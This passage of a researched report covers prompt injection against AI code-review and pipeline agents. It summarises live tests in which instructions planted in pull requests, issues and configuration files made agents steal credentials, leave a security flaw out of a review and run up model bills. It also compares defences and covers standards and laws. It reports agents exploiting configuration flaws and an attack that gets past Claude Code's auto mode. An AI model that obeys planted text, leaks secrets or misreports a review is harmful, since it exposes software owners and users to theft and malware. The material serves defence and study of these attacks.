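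Three events should stop all scans: use of the decoy, use of the real model key from an unexpected address, and a mismatch between the scanner's code and its lock file. Most other alarms should stop only the affected run. Otherwise, anyone who can open a pull request could shut down the scanner for the whole company by including a file that triggers an alarm.

Because merging requires a passing scan, stopping all scans also stops ordinary work. The team needs an emergency procedure for urgent changes, such as having two people review the change and record why they merged it without a scan. Scanning should resume only after somebody outside the scanner's pipeline has checked its code, credentials and stored files. The scanner should then rescan every change it passed since the first suspicious run.

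## What live tests show about attacks and defences

Wang and colleagues read workflows and judged 496 of them exploitable, but do not report attacking any of them. In *GitInject*, published in June 2026 and revised later that year, Isbarov and colleagues attacked working agents to find out which attacks succeed and which defences stop them.

### How GitInject tests an attack

GitInject is also the name of their open-source testing program, which runs every attack on GitHub itself:

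1. It creates a temporary public repository containing a real workflow, some source code and the secrets the workflow needs.
2. It places the attacker's text in a pull request, an issue or a configuration file.
3. It opens the pull request or issue, which starts the workflow on a real runner.
4. When the run ends, it checks the outcome, for example whether a token has appeared in a public comment.
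5. It deletes the repository.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, with five runs for each model. In 15 of the 23, the attack succeeded against at least one model.

| Attacker's goal | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
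| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Discover private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | 4 | 4 |

Unlike the public disclosures by Daelman, Khan and Guan, the second row includes a reviewer that an attacker misled. The pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests, but the code compared secret tokens in a way that could help an attacker guess them. Claude normally reported this flaw, but left it out of its review when the pull request also contained a configuration file with a statement that another team reviewed such code. A second model judged whether each review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand.

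The billing attack did the least damage. A pull request with the longest text GitHub allows cost the owner $1.11 in model fees if the agent followed the instructions in the text, and $0.32 if it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost at most $111.

All the tests assume that the agent starts without a maintainer's approval. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the ordinary pull_request trigger does not prevent a misled review or the theft of the job token. The Claude and Codex attacks used this trigger, but pull requests from forks normally get no model key, so an outsider could repeat the attacks only where the owner had arranged for the agent to receive one. A programmer with write access would not need that arrangement.

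### The same instructions in two places

Whether an attack worked often depended on where the attacker put the text. Most models refused instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, but obeyed the same instructions in a configuration file, which the harness presents as the owner's:

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
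|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the billing attack, which worked through pull request text even against Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

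The clearest comparison comes from an attempt to steal Google's model key. With each of the three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's text and succeeded in all five when it was in the configuration file. Isbarov and colleagues made 14 such comparisons across the seven models that obeyed configuration files. Only the configuration file worked in ten of them, and both routes worked in the other four.

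The exact wording of an attack seems to matter little. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each and tried the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked when placed in a configuration file and failed when placed in the pull request's text.

The same two attacks also worked through configuration files in all five runs on GitLab (another code-hosting site) and on Hugging Face. Token theft through the pull request's text succeeded every time on Hugging Face, but had failed on the other two sites. This may be because the Hugging Face agent does not separate the owner's instructions from outsiders' text, but the researchers did not check. A model's refusals on one platform are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

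### The two models that resisted, and their successors

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, resisted both configuration-file attacks, so a model can sometimes refuse harmful instructions even when the harness presents them as the owner's. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed the instructions in both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the tests cannot separate the effects of ability, training and the developer's standing instructions.

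All three companies have since released newer models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the configuration-file attacks on these models. The companies' own tests cover other forms of prompt injection, and newer models have not always done better on them. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7 in coding tests.

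Resistance to attacks improved again in later models. In its July 2026 system card (the report of test results that accompanies a model), Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding tests, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. A team should still repeat the configuration-file tests whenever its agent's model changes. It can use GitInject for this, since the researchers have released the program and all eleven attacks.

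### Which defences worked and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that use pull requests. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| Stored token removed | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four misled reviews, theft of Google's model key, the billing attack |
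| Tools restricted | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four misled reviews, the billing attack |
| Instruction files stripped | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Token theft and a misled review through pull request text, the billing attack |
| These three combined | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A misled review through pull request text, the billing attack |
| Author filter added | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None |

Removing the token that the checkout step leaves on disk stopped three attacks without blocking any useful work, so every team should remove it. This did not protect Google's model key, which the attack read from the memory of the agent's program.

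Restricting the agent's tools removed the shell commands used in the credential thefts. It could not prevent a misled review, because the agent can leave something out of a review without using a tool. The billing attack also still worked, because the provider charges for the text the agent reads, whatever the agent does next. The restriction also stopped the agent from completing one task, which needed a shell.

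Stripping means deleting all Markdown files from the agent's copy of the code. The instruction files in these tests were in that format, so stripping stopped every configuration-file attack. It did not remove the pull request's text, which the agent still had to read, and it also hides genuine changes to the documentation. Combining the three defences caused no more task failures than restricting tools alone or stripping files alone, so the same task probably failed in each case.

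Harnesses also load instructions from files other than Markdown. Gemini CLI accepts custom commands in TOML, a format for settings, and Claude Code Action accepts custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes, but a filter that removes only Markdown would miss them. A longer list of banned files would soon be out of date as providers add features, so loading such files only from the owner's branch is still safer.

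Even without the other defences, the author filter stopped all nine attacks by refusing to start the agent for anyone outside a list of trusted people. The agent completed four of the five tasks in that setup. That count understates how much useful work would be lost in an open-source project that gets most of its changes from outsiders, because none of those changes would receive an automatic review. The filter also does not protect against a harmful instruction file that somebody has already merged.

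The researchers also tried letting the agent give advice but not merge code. All nine attacks still worked because the agent started automatically and could leak a credential, run up the bill or leave a flaw out of its review without merging anything.

The tests covered only nine particular attacks, so two in nine getting through does not mean that 22% of all attacks would. The tests also used the same attacks against every defence, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first and might find another way to read a key after losing shell access.

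### Why simulators misjudged the attacks

Researchers often test agents in a simulator, a program that imitates the agent's tools and returns made-up results. This is faster and cheaper than running real workflows. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well such tests predict real attacks by running the same attacks in three simulators and comparing the results with live runs. They compared 69 combinations of attack, model and task, and the attack had succeeded live in 14 of them.

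| Simulator | Working attacks missed | Failed attacks wrongly predicted to work | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The attacks that the simulator missed relied on details of a real runner. A live agent that obeyed an instruction to read the repository's Git settings found a working token there, because the checkout step had stored it. In the simulator, the same command returned nothing, so the attack counted as a failure even though the model had obeyed.

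In other cases, AgentDojo wrongly predicted that an attack would succeed when a real runner would have blocked it. It predicted that some agents would leak a token from an environment variable or send data to an outside server, but in the live tests the sandbox hid the variable and the network rules blocked the connection.

Overall agreement is a poor measure here. A program that always answered "safe" would agree with the live results in 55 of 69 cases (79.7%), the same score as the two simulators that detected nothing.

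The comparison is unusually favourable to live testing because six of its ten attack tasks were chosen to depend on the state of a real runner. AgentDojo would probably miss fewer attacks in a more typical set of tasks. None of the three simulators was designed for build pipelines, and a simulator that included the runner's files and network rules could do better.

A small platform detail can decide whether an attack works. One of the team's own attacks, suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.5, hid instructions in the output of a failing test so that an agent repairing the build would move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When it came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

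### What five runs can establish

On GitHub, each attack either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. Five failures in a row look conclusive, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. Isbarov and colleagues used the Wilson method, a standard way of estimating the range of success rates compatible with a small number of trials. When every trial fails, the upper end of the 95% range is:

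*highest plausible success rate = 3.84 ÷ (number of runs + 3.84) = 3.84 ÷ 8.84 ≈ 43.4%*

An attack with a true success rate of 43.4% would still fail every run in about 6% of five-run tests. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

No combination tested on GitHub gave a mixture of successes and failures in its set of five attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would give a mixture about two times in three. Taken together, the results therefore show that middling success rates were probably uncommon in these tests, though a rate of 1% or 2% would usually have gone unnoticed.

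Such low rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is:

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 30 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so real attempts are not independent. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models and made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have broken about 27 of the scenarios at least once, but it broke 13. Assuming independence therefore overstated the number of vulnerable scenarios, though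 an attacker who could choose among the 40 would still have had 13 to exploit.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that they risk detection with each attempt. These obstacles are weaker for open-source pipelines, where anyone can read the workflow file. An attacker can copy the repository, make hundreds of attempts in private, much as Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy, and then use only the version that worked. Limiting how often outsiders can start the real agent would not prevent this.

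### Whether better models will solve the problem

Some people expect model training to remove most of the danger. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a test in which no attack worked in any of 129 browser scenarios.

The opposing view is that a pipeline's controls must assume an attacker can fool the model. The security specialist Bruce Schneier made an early statement of this view, which Willison quoted in August 2025: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, makes a related argument about security tools, warning that people who use agents to check outsiders' code are exposed to the risks the agents are supposed to detect.

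*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave that action out of its final answer. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model made a large difference. The overall success rate in coding scenarios was 2.51%.

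Even so, every model failed at times, and participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and variants of a single template succeeded in 21 scenarios across nine models. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the surrounding system as well as better training. Unlike most real attackers, their participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

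Models have improved considerably since that competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports results on a set of 1,804 attacks from such competitions. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and within 15 attempts they succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% in coding. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. A pipeline owner therefore can't assume that one company's progress applies to another company's agent.

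These tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security" because a model may still be vulnerable to new attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, as they do in a pipeline.

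The perfect browser score was also partly due to auto mode, a control outside the model that checks incoming text for planted instructions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without it, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August the researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that he says gets past auto mode about 80% of the time with Opus 5. More recently, *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with the other tests.

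The evidence supports using a resistant model, but not relying on one to protect valuable credentials. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of working, attackers who make 1,000 attempts can expect about one success. A maintainer can repair the damage in a minute if the agent can only add labels, but if it can read a publishing token, one success may be enough to send malware to every user of the software. A model ten times as resistant would make that outcome rarer, while removing the token from the job would stop attackers from causing it this way.

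A model's own resistance to attack matters most for the scanner's verdict, where controls outside the model are weakest. Of the defences in GitInject, only the author filter stopped the attack that misled the reviewer through the pull request's text. All three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted that attack in every run. But four of those six models obeyed the configuration-file attacks. Stripping the instruction files stopped those attacks regardless of how the model behaved. The owner of an AI scanner therefore has good reason to pay for a more resistant model, but still needs to keep outsiders' instruction files away from it.

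## What standards, official guidance and laws require

Government agencies and industry groups have recommended nearly all the controls in the earlier sections, some of them years before the Trivy attack. But very few of these recommendations bind a private company, and hardly any deal with a language model that reads strangers' text inside a pipeline. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026) says that agents raise problems that "existing frameworks weren't built to handle".

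### Rules for pipelines

In *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (June 2023), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommend short-lived credentials, least privilege, filtered network traffic, audit logs and a second person's approval for every code change. Aqua's personal access token was long-lived and worked across many repositories, contrary to the first two recommendations.

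NSA and CISA refer readers to OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* for more detail. OWASP advises owners to avoid running pipelines on outsiders' forks where they can, or to require a person's approval first. If a pipeline has to run code that nobody has reviewed, OWASP recommends running it on an isolated machine with no secrets.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades how well a software producer protects its builds and source code. Adoption is voluntary, but a producer that claims a level must meet its requirements. At Build Level 3, one build must not be able to influence another, and build steps must not be able to reach the keys that sign the provenance (the record of how the software was built). Level 3 does not limit outgoing connections, so a compliant build can still send source code to an outside server. SP 800-204D, a 2024 guide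 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends isolated build platforms.

These documents focus on code from strangers. NSA and CISA describe "poisoned pipeline execution", in which an attacker uses permissions in a repository to insert code or commands into the build. A hostile instruction file for an agent fits this description fairly well, since it is in the repository and changes what the pipeline does, but an issue containing planted instructions fits poorly, because an attacker can create one without having permissions in the repository or changing any file.

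### Guidance for agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies call strict least privilege critical and advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the last recommendation would rule out an AI scanner that reads valuable private code, and certainly one that runs in a release job.

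In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs updates can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group. If an agent in a pipeline can write to its own logs, an attacker could use the same weakness to erase the record of an attack. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer appropriate.

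US agencies published more detailed advice in October 2026. Its title refers to "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The advice is not limited to systems more capable than people.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices. The first includes least privilege, single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a way to stop an agent quickly. Operators should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes and security flaws, such as the package proxy flaw that OpenAI's agents used. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on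 securing the sandboxes in which developers test models.

The intended readers are mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, so a company with a modest AI scanner is only marginally part of that audience.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" narrowly, as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's limits. They count an attacker's planted text as an instruction, so they do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during the AISI test would qualify, but Daelman's theft of credentials through an issue would not. A company that built its alarms and drills around this definition alone would miss prompt injection, the main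 threat to pipeline agents, which it has to handle under its ordinary cyber security procedures.

Other bodies give similar advice. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists tool misuse, abuse of privileges and unexpected code execution as risks. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends that developers apply least privilege to each agent's tools. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents never use administrator rights, although every step on GitHub's hosted Linux and macOS runners can use them. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, a guide to agents' identities and permissions (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026).

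Companies can also seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and a customer could make the certificate a condition of a contract. Vuksan, whose company sells scanning of model files for malicious code, criticises AIUC-1 for treating such scanning as a supplemental control and for requiring checks on the model provider but not on suppliers further down the chain. The second criticism is still relevant to pipelines, because the Trivy attack reached its victims through a supplier other than the model provider.

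### Who should enforce least privilege

Least privilege has wide international support. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety that led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities. The report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, beginning with least privilege. It also divides the work of applying that principle among the organisations involved:

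| Role | Duty under the principle | Who has the role for the example scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task, check access before each tool call and limit the rate of calls | The maker of the harness |
| Deployer | Adapt permissions to the setting, require new authorisation for anything outside them and avoid excessive access to the machine | The company that runs the scanner |
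| Cloud platform | Supply isolated environments with restricted files and network access | GitHub |

Whoever controls the product that the agent runs in should enforce the isolation. For GitHub Agentic Workflows, that would be GitHub, which supplies both the harness's container and the machine it runs on. A team that writes its own workflow around a command-line agent has assembled the product itself, so it has more of the responsibility for isolation.

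The contributors acknowledge that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation and describe their findings as exploratory. The division of work can still help a company write a contract or decide which supplier to ask for a missing control. It would have helped in the dispute over Comment and Control, where an owner's settings, Anthropic's unrestricted tools and GitHub's shared machine all contributed to the exposure.

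### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Two of its three possible use cases, agents that analyse security information and agents in automated deployment pipelines, fit an AI scanner.

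In the paper, a request for comments, Booth and colleagues ask about several controls covered in the earlier sections, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. The project is to produce a practice guide with working examples. At first it will exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it will not address an outsider's agent that submits pull requests to an open-source project.

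NIST has since published two articles on the subject. *Back to the Future* (NIST), from August, draws partly on comments NIST received and criticises habits such as sharing credentials, giving agents long-lived keys and asking people for approval too often. The next in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

NIST is also preparing overlays, which explain how to apply SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. It published the concept paper for them in August 2025. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST), the project's page, lists several proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the page had no draft of either. The most developed overlay is for predictive AI, and NIST (2026) circulated an annotated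 outline of it in January.

Two related projects are also incomplete. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, and it is taking comments until 18 December. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists future work, including updating NIST's incident response guide and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users should each do after an incident.

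### How the documents cover six controls

SP 800-53 already contains rules that apply to agents as well as to other software. US federal agencies must apply a baseline set of its controls to their information systems, although they can adapt that baseline. Private companies may adopt SP 800-53 voluntarily or agree to it in a government contract. The table uses the baseline for systems of moderate importance.

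ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's use of AI. To be certified, a company must adopt the controls in Annex A of the standard or justify leaving them out.

In the table, "not addressed" means that the document has no separate rule on the control, though a general rule might still cover it.

| Document | Restricted triggers | Task-limited credentials | Isolation and network limits | Checked writes | Tamper-resistant logs | Incident response |
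|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, moderate baseline | Not addressed | Required for federal systems (AC-6) | Required for federal systems (SC-7, SC-39) | Required for federal systems (CM-3, CM-5) | Required for federal systems (AU-9) | Required for federal systems (IR-4, IR-6) |
| NSA and CISA, pipelines | Not addressed | Recommended (pp. 10–11) | Recommended (p. 12) | Recommended (p. 11) | Audit logs recommended (p. 14) | Resilience planning recommended (p. 15) |
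| OWASP, pipelines | Recommended (CICD-SEC-4) | Recommended (CICD-SEC-5, 6) | Recommended (CICD-SEC-4, 5) | Recommended (CICD-SEC-1) | Central logs recommended (CICD-SEC-10) | Not addressed |
| SLSA 1.2 | Not addressed | Required for signing keys (Build Level 3) | Isolation required, but no network limits (Build Level 3) | Two-person review required (Source Level 4) | Signed provenance required (Build Level 2) | Not addressed |
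| NIST, NSA and CISA, agents | Not addressed | Recommended (1.1) | Recommended (1.2, 1.5) | Not addressed | Evidence and secure monitors recommended (4, 5) | Recommended (1.7, 6–10) |
| OWASP, agents | Not addressed | Recommended (ASI03) | Recommended (ASI02, ASI05) | Recommended (ASI02) | Recommended (ASI10) | Recommended (ASI10) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Event logs required for certification (A.6.2.8) | Communication plan required for certification (A.8.4) |

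Restricted triggers have the weakest coverage. Of the documents here, only OWASP's pipeline list has a separate rule on who or what may start a run, and that rule is about outsiders' code. An owner could follow it fully and still let anyone start an agent by opening an issue, which is how the attack on Cline would have begun.

Most rules on checked writes were designed for people. They restrict who can make a change or require a second person to review it. They do not cover the finer checks an agent needs, such as confirming that its comment goes to the pull request under review. A signed provenance record identifies the build that produced a file, but it cannot serve as a log of the agent's run because it does not show what the agent read or which tool calls the harness refused.

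ISO/IEC 42001 covers the fewest controls because it is a management standard. An auditor can confirm that a company has assessed its risks and assigned responsibility for them, but certification does not show that a scanner's token is read-only.

### Which laws reach a company that runs an AI scanner

The answer depends mainly on what else the company does:

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Does running an AI scanner bring a company under it? |
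|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Normally only for a limited duty to disclose the use of AI |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU | No, but a company that sells software there is already covered |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | No |
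| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | No |

Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses an AI system at work is a deployer. The Act's detailed duties for deployers, such as keeping logs and assigning human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, which it lists by purpose. Checking code for flaws is not a listed purpose. Safety components of critical digital infrastructure are listed, but the Act's introductory recitals exclude components intended solely for cyber security.

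Using the scanner for a different purpose could bring it under the high-risk rules, even if its code stayed the same. The high-risk list includes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so the rules could apply if a company used the scanner's findings to rank its programmers or decide on promotions.

A company that builds a scanner and puts it into service under its own name may also count as a provider. Article 50 requires providers to make clear to people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A scanner that discusses pull requests with outside contributors should therefore be recognisable as AI, but this requirement does not limit the scanner's credentials.

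The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to pipelines. Its main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, will require manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and take them into account throughout design, development, production and maintenance. An agent that can publish the product is one of those risks, although the Act does not mention pipeline agents or prescribe controls for them. Software that volunteers publish outside any commercial activity is generally exempt. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties.

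The three US state laws regulate companies that develop models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. A bank that rents a model from a regulated developer to scan its code has no duties under these laws.

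SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which can include use in their own build pipelines. They must also report any incident in which a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A coding agent inside an AI company could cause such an incident, but an ordinary credential theft would be too minor to count, even though it might let an attacker send malware to thousands of users.

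### Missing tests, permissions and reporting duties

**A conformance test for pipeline agents.** SLSA gives build platforms requirements that an assessor can check, and AIUC-1 offers certification for agents in general, but none of the documents above provides an agreed test for an agent in a pipeline. Such a test would have to cover the whole workflow, because GitInject showed that a model could refuse an instruction in a pull request but obey it in a configuration file. The test could start the agent from an outsider's account, plant instructions in each place the harness reads, and look for secrets on disk and in memory. It could then try a forbidden network connection and an excessive write, and check whether the outside logs recorded both.

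GitInject's eleven public attacks would be a good start, but the tester would need to add new ones because vendors would soon train their models to resist a fixed set. The test result should also expire when the model, the harness or the workflow changes.

**A shared vocabulary for permissions.** It would be wrong to say that no shared format exists. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth 2.0, the standard by which one service gives another limited access. A program can use it to request a much narrower permission than a traditional token offers. For the example scanner, a request might look like this:

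```json
{
  "type": "pull_request_comment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "acme/shop/42"
}
```

This would allow only comments on pull request 42, whereas GitHub's permission to write to pull requests covers all of them. Related specifications include Transaction Tokens, which are intended to keep permissions from growing when one agent passes work to another, and AuthZEN, which gives programs a common way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action.

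The format leaves each service to define its own types. GitHub would have to define and enforce "pull_request_comment", and another code host might use a different name, or use the same name for a permission that also allows edits. A company that moves its scanner between hosts therefore has to translate its permissions by hand. Avoiding this would require an agreed list of pipeline actions with precise meanings, which does not yet exist. NIST's identity project could produce one, but NIST has not committed to it.

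**A duty to report an agent's misuse of credentials.** Part of this gap closed on 11 September 2026, when the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. A manufacturer must now report a severe incident that affects the security of its product, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or on users' systems. The Act's recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release updates.

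The reporting duty applies whether a person, a script or a misled agent caused the incident. If an attacker used an agent to steal a publishing token today, a manufacturer that sells in the EU would probably have to report the theft, even if the attacker had not yet used the token. The final report must include the likely root cause, so the authorities should learn about the agent's part.

The duty leaves many other cases uncovered. It does not apply to a company that writes software only for its own use. EU rules on essential services may require such a company to report a significant incident, and data protection law may apply if the agent exposed personal data, but neither covers every stolen token. The duty may also not apply when an agent misuses a credential to attack an outsider's project, as in the AISI test, because the attack may not affect the security of any product its operator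 sells. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after a control incident. Their advice is voluntary and does not treat prompt injection as the main cause of such an incident.

Near-misses also go largely unseen outside the company where they happen. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. Other teams would learn something useful from a case where an agent finds a usable token and fails to send it out, but the company may have no duty to tell anyone.

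### Whether pipeline agents need a standard of their own

The best argument against a new standard is that organisations haven't applied the existing ones. Cline gave its issue agent shell access it did not need and later revoked the wrong token, and Trivy's pipeline gave a powerful token to a job that did not need it. Least privilege and competent credential management, neither of which requires a theory of how language models work, would have prevented much of the damage in both cases.

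Official guidance is largely consistent with this view. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". NIST traces many of the problems with agents to weaknesses that identity specialists have tried to fix for decades. A separate standard for agents could even do harm if it led a company to give the scanner to an AI governance team and leave the scanner's tokens out of the normal security review.

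Supporters of a dedicated standard can say that existing rules are hard to apply to a program that chooses its own actions. Conventional access control checks whether a credential permits an operation. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's operator must also know whose authority a request relies on, since a person, a company, a main agent and its helpers may all be involved. The tool that receives the request may also return text that changes the agent's next decision. The researchers want every important action to be traceable to a person, within the limits that person set, and open to challenge afterwards, but they found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. They acknowledge that none of the underlying security principles is new.

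ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use established frameworks, but warn that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

An overlay on existing controls would suit pipelines better than a new standard. SP 800-53 already requires least privilege, and an overlay could explain that an agent's permissions include every secret its process can read, even those nobody meant to give it. It could also add issues and comments to the list of events that need restriction, and require harnesses to load instruction files only from the owner's branch. NIST's planned overlay for single agents is the obvious place for these rules. However, NIST has been slow. It had published no draft more than a year after the concept paper, while GitHub changed several of the relevant defaults within six months.

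Access-control rules cannot stop an AI scanner that stays within its permissions from passing a dangerous change. A standard for scanners would therefore need a measure of the flaws they miss, including flaws in code that contains text written to mislead the scanner.
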